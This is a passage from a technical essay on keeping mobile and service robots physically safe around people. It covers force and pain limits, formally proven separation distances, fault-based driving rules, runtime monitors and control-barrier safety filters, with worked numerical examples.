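Power and force limiting distinguishes two kinds of contact. In *transient* contact, the person's body can recoil from the robot, and the force rises quickly and then falls. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot can clamp a body part against a surface such as a wall or a table, and the force builds up slowly and remains after the robot has stopped. A robot that freezes on contact may therefore leave someone's hand trapped.

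For transient contact, *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning* converts a force limit into a speed limit. The model treats the robot and the body part as two masses, mᵣ and mₕ, which meet through a spring of stiffness k. The energy of the approach is ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/mᵣ + 1/mₕ, and a spring compressed to a force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal at the maximum permitted force gives

v_max = (F_max/√k) · √(1/mᵣ + 1/mₕ).

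*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) proposes a limit of 110 newtons for a blunt blow to the breastbone. If k is 25,000 newtons per metre and mₕ is 40 kilograms, both invented values, a robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms may move at up to 0.25 metres per second, and a 300-kilogram delivery robot at up to 0.12 metres per second. At the Qingdao robots' speed of 2.0 metres per second, the delivery robot would hit the visitor with about 1,900 newtons, seventeen times the limit. That figure is rough because real tissue is not a simple spring, but a robot this heavy and fast clearly has to rely on distance rather than gentle contact.

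The force limits come from experiments on pain. ISO/TS 15066 requires that accidental contact not go beyond the onset of pain, and lists limits for 29 places on the body. According to Behrens and colleagues, the pressure limits come from a study in which experimenters pressed a small, fairly sharp-edged block against 100 people. The limits for blunt contact and for impacts were estimates from the literature, which the standard's drafters considered preliminary.

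Behrens and colleagues tried to replace those estimates by testing 112 people at 28 places on the body, with a hand-cranked press for clamping and a pendulum for impacts. Participants wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds so that they would not tense up. The experimenters raised the load until the participant reported slight pain. Physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle as too dangerous, so its limit is an estimate based on the temple. The table gives some of the study's proposed limits for blunt contact, which are not the limits in the standard.

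| Place on the body | Clamping (N) | Impact (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 40 | 70 |
| Breastbone | 80 | 110 |
| Palm | 150 | 330 |
| Middle of the shin | 150 | 260 |

On average, people tolerated 1.8 times as much force in a blunt impact as in blunt clamping, so a specification with one force limit for both will set it too low for impacts, too high for clamping, or both.

The proposals set the limit "not beyond the onset of pain" at the 75th percentile of the measured thresholds, as the standard does for its pressure limits, so three quarters of the group would feel some pain before the force reached the limit. The margin against injury is larger. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the force that first causes pain, and they worry that limits based on pain will make robots too slow to be worth using.

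Other experiments have produced different thresholds. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports that pain began below the ISO/TS 15066 limits, although very few participants had even minor bruises after reaching the most pain they could bear. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which tested 37 participants, attributes the considerable differences between studies to their contact conditions. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the new edition of the standard requires installers to measure contact forces and pressures. But its annex of contact limits is "informative", meaning guidance, while its annex on separation distance is "normative", meaning binding.

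### Outside the factory

None of this applies to the robot in the hospital corridor, because ISO restricts the standard to workplaces closed to the public, where the people present are working adults. The standard excludes healthcare, consumer products, service robots that the public can approach, and the hazards of robots on mobile platforms.

The safety standard for service robots is ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. A replacement reached the final approval stage in July 2025, and in June 2026 the web page for ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed it as a draft awaiting approval. The new edition will cover personal and commercial service robots but not medical applications. It probably covers a robot that carries medicine but does not treat patients, though this is not clear from the published summary. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024),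 contains no requirements for robots taking part in road traffic, so it would not give a sidewalk robot any rules for crossing the street.

A hospital can still sensibly adopt the factory formulas, but it should check the numbers first. A child running down a corridor moves faster than the factory figure of 1.6 metres per second. Behrens and colleagues tested only people aged 16 to 67 and excluded anyone with a medical condition that might have caused complications, and many people on a ward have such a condition.

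### Why "never collide" is too much to ask

Even with the right limits, no robot can guarantee that it will never be in a collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gives the example of a car hemmed in by traffic on a motorway. The car cannot stop the others from driving into it, and it could rule out such situations only by staying in the parking lot. A robot in a corridor is in the same position when someone looking at a phone walks into it.

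The factory rule already makes an exception for stopped robots. Certifico's copy of ISO/TS 15066 defines the protective separation distance as the shortest permissible distance between a person and any *moving* hazardous part of the robot system, so people may come as close as they like once the robot has stopped.

*Passive safety* generalizes this exception by requiring that the robot never be moving when a collision occurs. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) defines it and three related guarantees. In the paper's notation, p is the robot's position, o is the position of an obstacle (which may be a person), s is the robot's speed, and V is the obstacles' maximum speed.

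| Guarantee | What must always hold | What others must do |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | ‖p − o‖ > 0 | Stay where they are |
| Passive safety | s ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > 0 | Move no faster than V |
| Passive friendly safety | s ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > V²/2bₒ + τV | Also react within τ and be able to brake at bₒ or harder |
| Passive orientation safety | As for passive safety, except for obstacles that were out of view when the robot chose its path, provided that it stays inside the area it could see | Move no faster than V |

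All four are safety properties in the sense of Alpern and Schneider, but passive friendly safety also requires that, once the robot has stopped, the obstacle can stop without hitting it. This requirement is a small part of the options reading of interference, since it concerns what a person *could* do. The distance in the table guarantees that possibility, so an auditor who trusts the assumptions needs to check only the distance.

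### From a guarantee to a distance

A controller can't use "never moving when a collision occurs" directly. It needs to know, at each decision, whether it may speed up or has to brake. Mitsch and colleagues derive the answer from the robot's maximum acceleration A, its minimum braking rate b and the longest time ε between two decisions. For static safety, the robot may accelerate only if its distance from the obstacle exceeds

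s²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εs).

The first term is the ordinary braking distance. The second covers the worst case, in which the robot accelerates for the whole interval ε before it can decide again and then brakes from the higher speed. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second, with b = 2 and A = 1 metre per second squared and ε = 0.1 seconds, the two terms are 0.25 and 0.16 metres, so the robot may accelerate towards a parcel more than 0.41 metres away.

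Passive safety has to allow for people who walk towards the robot:

s²/2b + Vs/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(s + V)).

In the worst case, the robot needs 0.65 seconds to come to rest. At V = 1.6 metres per second, the visitor covers 1.04 metres in that time, and the required distance rises to 1.45 metres. If the robot is only holding its speed, a refined version of the rule replaces A with the actual acceleration, which is zero, and 1.31 metres is enough.

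That refined version is the factory formula in different notation. With a stopping time of 0.3 seconds (b = 3.33), it gives 0.89 metres, which matches the first three rows of the separation table. Mitsch and colleagues also include a sensor allowance, as the factory formula does, by adding the margin of error in the robot's own position to the distance. They also allow for brakes that work less well than expected. If a wet floor halves both acceleration and braking, the robot may still accelerate fully on a dry patch and then brake on a wet one, so the distance for passive safety grows from 1.45 to 2.63 metres.

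Passive friendly safety adds V²/2bₒ + τV so that the other party also has room to stop. If the visitor needs half a second to react, he covers 0.80 metres before he starts to slow down. Braking at 2 metres per second squared takes him another 0.64 metres. The extra 1.44 metres bring the total to 2.89 metres.

The distances are also conservative because of how the proof measures them. To keep the arithmetic manageable, it measures distance separately along two axes and requires the larger value to exceed the limit. For a person standing diagonally ahead, the real distance may have to be up to 1.4 times the limit.

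Under passive safety, a robot has to stop when someone approaches from behind, even if driving on would have kept it out of the way. Mitsch and colleagues think stopping may still be right among pedestrians, but not on a road with lanes. Passive orientation safety, a more lenient rule, exists to avoid such stops. It makes the robot responsible for the obstacles it can see, and the robot must be able to stop inside the area it can see. At a blind corner, the robot in the example needs at least 0.41 metres of visible path ahead. It then doesn't have to treat every hidden spot as occupied, but if a child steps out from behind a cupboard and is hit, the child is at fault under the definition. A hospital should not accept that, and would need a speed limit at corners as well.

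### What the proofs establish

Mitsch and colleagues proved that their controllers keep all four guarantees, using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software decisions with continuous motion. The core is an invariance argument. For passive safety, the condition that every step preserves is

s ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > s²/2b + Vs/b,

which means that a moving robot always has room to brake before the person can reach it. Another proof lets obstacles change direction as often as they like between the robot's decisions.

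Since A, b, ε and V are symbols, the proofs hold for any values, so a manufacturer can use its own. The proofs also apply to other control software, as long as a monitor checks each command against the distance rule. They don't establish that the chosen values are correct for a particular corridor. If someone runs at 3 metres per second, the robot would need 2.36 metres instead of 1.45, and a theorem with V = 1.6 does not apply. A monitor can at least report that the person has exceeded the assumed speed.

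A more basic weakness of passive safety is that a robot standing still satisfies it anywhere. The robot on the curb cut in Pittsburgh was passively safe throughout. It may even have satisfied the passive friendly condition, because the wheelchair user could have braked before reaching it, but braking would have left the user in front of the traffic. The definition guarantees enough room to stop, but not a suitable place to stop. The same problem arises with every fallback action.

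### A duty of care in formulas

On roads, nobody can keep enough distance to be safe from everything other drivers might do, so the law requires only reasonable care. This is the *duty of care* in tort law, which applies when people's actions could harm others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expressed one interpretation of this duty mathematically as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. A car that follows it should never cause an accident, though it may still be in one.

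"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes a formal rule partly because testing takes too long. Its target is one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. To demonstrate that statistically, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles and start again after every change to the planning software.

The model formalizes five rules. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way unless others give it, and should be careful where visibility is limited. A driver who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so.

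For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the minimum following distance is

d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B).

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at B at most. The first three terms are the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's. Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car needs 65.4 metres to stop and the front car needs 25.0, so the gap must be at least 40.4 metres.

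When the gap falls below d, the situation counts as dangerous, and the rear car has to make a "proper response" by braking at b or harder once ρ has passed. An inductive proof shows that a car which always responds this way never hits the car in front, provided that the front car brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. If everyone obeys the full set of rules, no collisions occur in the model.

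Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also considered a reading much closer to "do not interfere", in which a careful car's actions should not affect other road users. The car could then change lanes only if everyone else could carry on exactly as before. This is strict noninterference applied to driving, and strict noninterference already failed for machines that share pipes with people. They rejected the reading as valid but useless, since such a car would block traffic. Their rules let a car make others slow down, within limits on how suddenly.

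The proof assumes that the front car brakes no harder than B, but the rear car can't know how hard the car in front can brake. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 instead of 8, it stops in 5 metres less and the cars may collide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede this. A very large B would cover every case, but each car would then have to treat the one ahead as if it were standing still. The researchers want regulators to choose the values, which would leave the risk in place but replace a private engineering choice with a public number that an auditor can check.

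A more troubling objection is that a car can kill someone without being at fault. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, and the car has priority and may drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible. The rule about avoidable accidents partly answers the objection, because it requires the car to brake or swerve if that would help. But the rule covers only manoeuvres that break none of the other rules, and it relies on a simple prediction of what the other party will do next. The result may be acceptable to a court, but an instruction not to hurt people is stricter than an instruction not to be at fault, and whoever writes the specification should know which one it contains.

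The model also relies on lanes and priority rules, which hospital corridors lack. For open areas such as parking lots, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare all the paths that each party could take while braking or driving on. They draw a circle with a radius of 50 centimetres around a pedestrian standing in a residential street, because the pedestrian could move that far by starting to walk, noticing the car after half a second and stopping. The car must be able to stop outside that circle. A hospital could use the same method and give people priority everywhere, which would at least remove disputes over who should have yielded.

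### When the moment of impact is not enough

A single state is often not enough to determine fault. In *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness*, Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer compare two crashes in which one car runs into the back of another. The front car is to blame in the first crash because it has just cut in, and the rear car is to blame in the second because its driver has fallen asleep. The positions and speeds at the moment of collision may be identical in both, so we can't distinguish the crashes with a predicate about that moment, and the specification has to refer to the trace.

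Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assigns fault by looking back to the moment when the situation became dangerous. A situation is dangerous only when the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. If the cars were side by side and the sideways gap was the last to become too small, the car moving sideways toward the other had to stop that sideways movement. If they were in the same lane and the lengthwise gap was the last to become too small, the rear car had to brake. An auditor with a record of both distances over time can work out who failed to respond.

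The party at fault may not be involved in the collision. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer describe a car that cuts in front of another, whose driver changes lanes to avoid it and hits a third. The car that cut in drives away undamaged. In a hospital, a delivery robot might pull out of a doorway abruptly, making a porter swerve and push a bed into a visitor. The robot would not have broken a rule against contact, because it touched nobody. It would have broken a rule about distance, because it entered the corridor when the porter was already too close. Rules about a machine's own conduct can therefore cover cases that rules about collisions miss, but they can only be applied if the robot keeps its log even when it was not involved in an accident.

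Under some rules, a collision can be no robot's fault. Suppose a robot is at fault only if it hits something that was within its field of responsibility when it began a manoeuvre. Two robots that pass outside each other's fields and both turn sharply can then collide without either being at fault. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer argue that if exactly one party were at fault in every possible collision, robots that each avoided being at fault would together avoid all avoidable collisions. The three researchers do not know how to prevent accidents to which several robots contribute when none of them can tell that it is contributing.

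The approach works less well for delays. The robots that froze in the hallways of Changi General Hospital were each behaving safely, and neither was more to blame. If one robot's task is to stay in a spot indefinitely and another's is to reach that spot, no rule of conduct lets both succeed. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer suggest agreements about space and time, such as letting each robot enter another's area for a limited period. In a corridor, the robot heading for the ward could have the passage for the next thirty seconds. A monitor can check that rule, and it also settles which robot has to back up.

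## Monitors that check the rule while the machine runs

Engineers rarely write the monitor for such a rule by hand. In *runtime verification*, which checks a system against a formula while it runs, a program generates the monitor from the formula. The monitor does not have to analyse the controller's code, which helps when the controller is a neural network. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes such controllers as hard to interpret and unreliable in situations unlike their training.

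### From formula to verdict

One common technique, *formula progression*, rewrites the formula after each state into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. Suppose the robot must keep its side tray folded until the visitor has gone, written *folded* U *gone*, where U means "until". Once the visitor has gone, the formula becomes "true". While he is there, the formula stays the same if the tray is folded and becomes "false" if the tray comes out. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) proves that this technique is sound and complete for finite traces.

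Another technique does most of the computation before the robot starts. The program builds two automata, machines that accept or reject infinite sequences of states. One accepts the sequences that satisfy the formula, and the other accepts those that violate it. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the formula, "satisfied" if none could violate it, and "undecided" otherwise. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* describes how to combine the two automata into one finite-state machine that outputs the verdict directly, so the monitor only has to look up its next state. In the worst case, the size of this machine grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but the machines for simple rules are small. The machine for G (near → slow) needs only two states, "undecided" and "violated".

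As *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) points out, a monitor that has reported "satisfied" or "violated" never changes its verdict. If the robot passes someone too fast at nine in the morning, the monitor reports "violated" for the rest of the day, however well the robot behaves afterward. A hospital that wants to count violations has to restart the monitor after each one, or check near → slow separately at every sample.

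### How close the robot came

These verdicts are the same for a machine that narrowly avoids a collision and one that stays well clear. *Signal temporal logic* distinguishes the two by also giving each trace a number. Tumova and colleagues explain that it extends linear temporal logic to quantities that vary continuously, such as distance and speed, and adds explicit time limits. G with the subscript [0,10] means "at all times in the next ten seconds", and F with the same subscript means "at some time in the next ten seconds". The until operator also takes a time interval.

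*Robustness* is a number that is positive if the trace satisfies the formula by some margin and negative if the trace violates it. The monitor calculates it for the innermost parts of the formula first, then works outwards.

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | μ(x) |
| not φ | The robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two values |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two values |
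| φ always, within an interval | The smallest value of φ in the interval |
| φ eventually, within an interval | The largest value of φ in the interval |

Suppose the hospital requires that the robot always be at least 1.0 metre from the visitor or move at no more than 0.25 metres per second. With d for distance and v for speed, the rule is

G (d ≥ 1.0 ∨ v ≤ 0.25).

The robustness at each sample is the larger of d − 1.0 and 0.25 − v.

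| d (m) | v (m/s) | d − 1.0 | 0.25 − v | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

"Always" takes the smallest of these values, so the robustness of the trace is −0.05, which means the robot violated the rule. The robot was too close at both the second and third samples, but it was slow enough at the second and slightly too fast at the third.

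However, the 0.5 in the last column is a distance in metres, while the other two values are speeds in metres per second. A robot passing at 1.0 metre per second and a distance of 0.95 metres would score −0.05, the same as the robot that passed at 0.3 metres per second. Measuring distance in centimetres changes the fast robot's score to −0.75 and leaves the slow one's at −0.05. The choice of units can therefore change which violation looks worse, though not whether a robot broke the rule. A better specification divides each difference by a scale that someone has justified, such as the distance or speed that meaningfully changes the risk. An auditor should ask for those scales before comparing scores from two robots.

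Robustness also helps with the gaps between samples. If the robot moves at up to 1.0 metre per second and the visitor at up to 1.6, the distance between them can change by at most 0.13 metres in a twentieth of a second. With ten samples a second, every moment is within a twentieth of a second of a sample. A monitor that requires 1.13 metres at each sample can guarantee at least 1.0 metre in between, provided that neither moves faster than assumed.

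### Rules that no monitor can settle

In monitoring theory, a finite trace is a *bad prefix* if every continuation violates the formula, and a *good prefix* if every continuation satisfies it. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) attributes these two terms to the computer scientists Kupferman and Vardi. An *ugly prefix* is a finite trace that cannot be extended into either, so the monitor will report "undecided" forever.

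An undecided trace need not be ugly. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) shows this with a formula of the same form as the tray rule. While the visitor stays and the tray is folded, the verdict is "undecided", but it would be settled if the visitor left or the tray opened. A formula is *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes. Bollig proves that all safety properties are monitorable. Co-safety properties, which a finite trace can show to be satisfied, are all monitorable too. "The medicine eventually reaches the ward" is a co-safety property, so the monitor can at least confirm a delivery. Combining monitorable formulas with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another monitorable formula.

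The rule "put back whatever you moved" is not monitorable if it has no deadline. As a formula, it is

G (moved → F back),

where *moved* is true when the robot moves the parcel and *back* is true when the parcel is in its original place. Take any finite trace, however badly the robot has behaved. The robot could still put the parcel back and never touch it again, which would satisfy the formula. It could also move the parcel once more and leave it there for ever, which would violate it. Every finite trace is therefore ugly. A parcel could block a fire door for a year and the monitor would still report "undecided".

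With a ten-minute limit on F, the rule becomes a safety property. If the robot moves the parcel at 14:05 and it is not back by 14:15, the monitor reports a violation. The robustness score measures how close the robot came to complying. If "back" means within 10 centimetres of the original place and the robot never gets the parcel closer than 30 centimetres, the score is −0.2 metres. Somebody has to choose the time limit, and a parcel in front of a fire door needs a shorter one than a parcel in an empty alcove.

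### Checking the assumptions behind a proof

In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) use a tank that must not overflow to show why monitoring the safety rule is not enough. A monitor that compares the water level with the maximum raises the alarm only when the tank is already overflowing. Monitoring the invariant from the safety proof, which in this example is the same statement as the rule, does not help either, because once the system has left the invariant, the proof no longer covers what the controller does next.

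ModelPlex instead generates monitors that check whether the machine and its surroundings still behave as the proof assumed. Suppose the tank can hold 100 litres and now contains 95, and the controller runs at least once every ten seconds. The proof allows an inflow of at most (100 − 95)/10 = 0.5 litres per second, because a faster inflow could overfill the tank before the controller next runs. The table shows how the three types of monitor apply this model.

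| Monitor | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Whether the model permits the command | It rejects an inflow of 0.8, which could bring the level to 103 litres |
| Prediction monitor | Whether the command stays safe if the real flow differs from it by a limited amount | If the flow can be off by 0.1, it rejects 0.45, which could bring the level to 100.5 litres |
| Model monitor | Whether the model can explain the change between two measurements | After ten seconds at 0.4, the level should be between 98 and 100 litres, so a reading of 96 means that something is wrong |

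In the last case, the tank is in no danger of overflowing, but it may have a leak or a stuck valve, and the proof no longer applies. If the model monitor fails often, Mitsch and Platzer advise revising the model.

These monitors check whether any run of the model could lead from the previous measured state to the current one. Checking this directly would mean solving differential equations while the machine runs, so a theorem prover works out beforehand an arithmetic condition that guarantees such a run exists. The machine then only has to insert its measurements. The condition may be stricter than necessary, so the monitor can raise false alarms, but it will not miss a mismatch at the measured moments. Extending the guarantee to the moments between measurements, and to the future, also requires a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model.

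Mitsch and colleagues used the method to generate a controller monitor from their proof of passive safety. The monitor accepts a command to brake or stay stopped, and it accepts a command to accelerate if the distance exceeds the limit in the proof. It also checks that the other party's measured speed does not exceed the assumed maximum V. If any check fails, the robot takes a fail-safe action such as stopping.

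Stopping may not be enough once an assumption about people has failed. Suppose V is 1.6 metres per second and a visitor comes round a corner 1.45 metres away, running at 3 metres per second. In the earlier example, the robot could still safely accelerate towards someone walking at that distance. The monitor reports the excessive speed immediately, and the robot, which is moving at 1 metre per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Although the monitor has worked correctly, the robot still breaks the rule, because the visitor reaches it after about 0.4 seconds, while it is moving at about 0.2 metres per second.

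Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, put monitors of this type on a small robot, the GoPiGo3, and drove it at up to 25 centimetres per second towards an obstacle 75 centimetres away. The controller monitor allowed the robot to move only if its distance from the obstacle was at least εV, where V is now the robot's own maximum speed and ε is the longest time between two decisions. One controller they tested was deliberately faulty and sped up near the obstacle. The monitor replaced its commands with a stop about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot came to rest about 2.6 centimetres from it. The robot also stopped in time when the obstacle moved towards it.

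Bohrer and colleagues tested malicious obstacles and large sensor disturbances in simulation, and the monitor recognised both as departures from the model. They say that no fallback is guaranteed to be safe once all the physical assumptions have failed. If rounding makes it unclear whether a command passes the check, their program stops the robot. The program has no such protection against an obstacle that is missing from the data, and the distance sensor detected obstacles only about 94% of the time.

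### Warnings before the violation

A *predictive monitor* can give a verdict earlier than an ordinary one because it checks only the continuations that a model of the system allows. It reports "violated" as soon as all of them break the rule and "satisfied" as soon as all of them satisfy it.

*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) describes such a monitor, built for a rover that measures radiation at five points in a simulated nuclear waste store. If a reading is orange or red, the rover must return to the entrance and abort its mission. A gate first checks each event and rejects any that the model does not allow, such as continuing to the next point after a red reading. If the event passes, the predictive monitor combines the model with the automata for the rule and its negation to determine which outcomes are still possible.

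A rejection, unlike a violation, means that the rover has stopped behaving as the model describes, so the monitor's predictions no longer apply. Predictive verdicts are therefore less final than ordinary ones. For example, after a red reading, the monitor may report that the rover is certain to abort, but the rover may carry on.

Ferrando and colleagues made 27 runs and measured how many events earlier the predictive monitor reached its verdict. They report no tests on a physical rover.

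| Mission | Requirement | Verdict | Events gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Complete the mission | Satisfied | 0 |
| Normal | Visit all five points | Satisfied | 8 |
| Red reading, then abort | Complete the mission | Violated | 2 |
| Red reading, then abort | Abort after a dangerous reading | Satisfied | 1 |

On the rover's model, monitoring took an average of 1.84 milliseconds per event. The time rose steeply on larger artificial models with many connections between states. The monitor took about 8 milliseconds per event with 50 states. With 200, it needed more than six minutes of preparation and then about 0.7 seconds per event, during which a hospital robot moving at 1 metre per second would travel 0.7 metres. Ferrando and colleagues attribute the slowness to the present implementation and suggest replacing the predictive part with a faster one.

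Prediction works well for the rover because its model leaves few choices after a red reading, but people in a corridor have many more. If the model allows the visitor to stop or turn back at any moment, a violation of the distance rule is almost never inevitable until it happens, so the predictive monitor's verdict stays inconclusive for too long.

A useful warning near people has to come when a violation becomes *possible*. To slow from 1.0 to 0.25 metres per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.375 seconds and 0.23 metres. The visitor can walk 0.60 metres towards it in that time. The robot therefore has to start braking when the visitor is 1.83 metres away if it is to reach 0.25 metres per second by the time they are 1.0 metre apart, and this doesn't include any allowance for its reaction time. Many of these warnings will concern visitors who were about to stop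 anyway. Safety filters, which correct the machine's commands, rely on similar calculations.

*Runtime Consultants* (Fisman and Sudit, 2025) proposes a program that recommends what to do next. It leaves the machine's commands unchanged and adjusts its advice after each step, whether or not anyone followed it, as a car's navigation system does after a missed turn. The intended users include surgeons and pilots as well as automatic controllers. The paper develops the theory but does not test it on a machine. Such advice would suit the water district's operators, who may have minutes to choose between valves, better than a robot with a third of a second to brake.

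### A stop rule on a real robot

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) combined proof, monitoring and intervention in a robot for inspecting nuclear sites. One part of the software plans routes and drives the robot. A separate safety program reads distances from a laser scanner and orders a stop if anything is within 5 centimetres. A third component passes the route planner's speed commands to the motors, but replaces them with zero when the safety program orders a stop.

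Benjumea and colleagues used a model checker to examine every possible behaviour of the safety program. The tool could not handle explicit time limits, so they verified

G (too close → F stopped),

which has the same form as "put back whatever you moved". A robot that took an hour to stop would satisfy it. The formula is also about the program's *beliefs*. If the program believes that the robot is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. The proof does not establish that the scanner is accurate or that the brakes work, and Benjumea and colleagues list real-time verification as future work.

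A proof made with a second tool shows that a simplified model of the component in the middle sends only speed commands of zero after a stop order. The proof does not cover the Python code on the robot.

Tests covered some of what the proofs left out. In a simulated waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The safety program stopped it so often that Benjumea and colleagues had to adjust the route planner, which suggests that the planner needed supervision. They then ran the software on a four-wheeled Scout Mini in a laboratory with cones and barrels, and moved some of these while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. They do not say how many trials they ran.

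Five centimetres is enough only for a slow robot. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared (invented values), a robot can stop within that distance only if it is moving at 0.29 metres per second or less. The requirement contains no speed limit, so a fast robot could order a stop at the right moment and still hit the barrel.

The prototype also runs the safety program and the route planner on the same hardware, with the same laser scanner, so a scanner fault could give both of them wrong data. Benjumea and colleagues want a final version to give each its own computer and sensors. They also warn that the robot may stop next to something hazardous.

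### Events missing from the trace

The safety program in Safe-ROS uses only the shortest distance in each scan. A person and a barrel at the same distance produce the same reading, so the program could not check a rule that applies only to people. To check the rule about putting parcels back, the trace has to include where each parcel was and whether the robot moved it. If the robot records only its own position and speed, the monitor cannot detect that it pushed a parcel down the corridor.

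The designer's choice of events can have the same effect. Varanus, the program that forms the gate in Predictive Varanus, has a permissive mode that ignores any event not in its model. This is useful when a robot sends many irrelevant messages. But if the model leaves out "object pushed", the monitor also ignores the message needed to detect that interference.

Even a complete trace does not help if harm is sudden and permanent. In the water district, the pressure at the dialysis clinic usually falls gradually, so engineers can set the alarm to go off while robustness is still positive. If the pressure is dropping by 0.1 bar a minute, an alarm at 0.5 bar above the minimum gives operators five minutes to act. But a monitor can't warn that the robot's wheel is about to crush a parcel if the trace records only whether the parcel is intact, because it is intact in one sample and crushed in the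 next.

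## Safe sets and filters that correct the machine's commands

To keep a wheel off a parcel, a robot's controller has to act while the robot can still stop, so it has to predict where the robot's motion can lead. Control engineers handle this by keeping the system inside a *safe set*, a set of states from which the controller can always keep the system within the allowed states. A *safety filter* changes each proposed command only as much as needed to keep the system in that set.

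### Allowed states and safe states

A state can be allowed without being safe. Suppose a hospital forbids its robot to touch anyone, and the robot is one metre from a visitor who is standing still. This state is allowed because the robot is not touching him. But if the robot is moving towards him at 2.0 metres per second and brakes at no more than 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1.33 metres to stop, so it will hit him at 1.0 metre per second whatever the controller does.

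Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works out the boundary for a robot driving towards a wall. If p is the distance to the wall, v the speed of approach and b the strongest braking, every state with p ≥ 0 is allowed, but only states with

p ≥ v²/2b

are safe. A robot moving away from the wall is safe at any distance.

A safe set must be *controlled invariant*, meaning that from every state in it, some choice of permitted commands keeps the system inside for ever. For a particular controller, engineers can require *forward invariance*, meaning that every trace that starts in the set stays in it. In their proof of passive safety, Mitsch and colleagues preserve the condition that a moving robot always has room to brake, which describes a set of this type.

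The *maximal safe set* contains every state from which the machine can still obey the rule. Engineers may use a smaller safe set that is easier to describe, but the machine then has to avoid some harmless states.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A *control barrier function* h assigns a number to each state x. The number is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside. To keep the system inside, it would be enough to stop h from falling whenever it reaches zero, but a robot could then arrive at the boundary at full speed. The barrier condition therefore limits the fall everywhere:

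ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x).

Here ḣ(x, u) is the rate at which h changes under the command u, and γ is a positive number called the gain. A smooth function h qualifies as a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one command within the machine's limits satisfies the condition. As long as the machine's commands satisfy it, a margin that starts at h₀ is still at least h₀e^(−γt) after t seconds, so it never becomes negative.

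Given a proposed command u₀, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over the permitted commands u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x).

In many robot models, the command u enters the equations of motion linearly. The safety condition is then a linear inequality in u, and a computer can solve for the corrected command many times per second. The proposed command may come from a route planner, a neural network or a person with a joystick, because the filter only needs the command itself.

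Suppose the robot must stay at least 1.0 metre from people, so that h = d − 1.0, where d is the distance to the nearest person. Suppose also that the gain is 1 per second and the controller sets the robot's speed directly. If a visitor is standing still 1.6 metres away, h is 0.6 and the robot may approach at up to 0.6 metres per second. The filter reduces a proposed speed of 1.0 metre per second to 0.6 and leaves a proposed speed of 0.4 unchanged.

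If the visitor walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the distance shrinks faster than the condition allows unless the robot retreats at 0.9 metres per second. A robot that cannot reverse can at best stand still, and the visitor comes within a metre of it after 0.4 seconds.

Changing the gain does not solve this. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a higher gain as less restrictive but more myopic, as the example shows.

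| Gain (per second) | Fastest approach to a still visitor 1.6 m away (m/s) | Distance below which standing still no longer satisfies the condition, if the visitor approaches at 1.5 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

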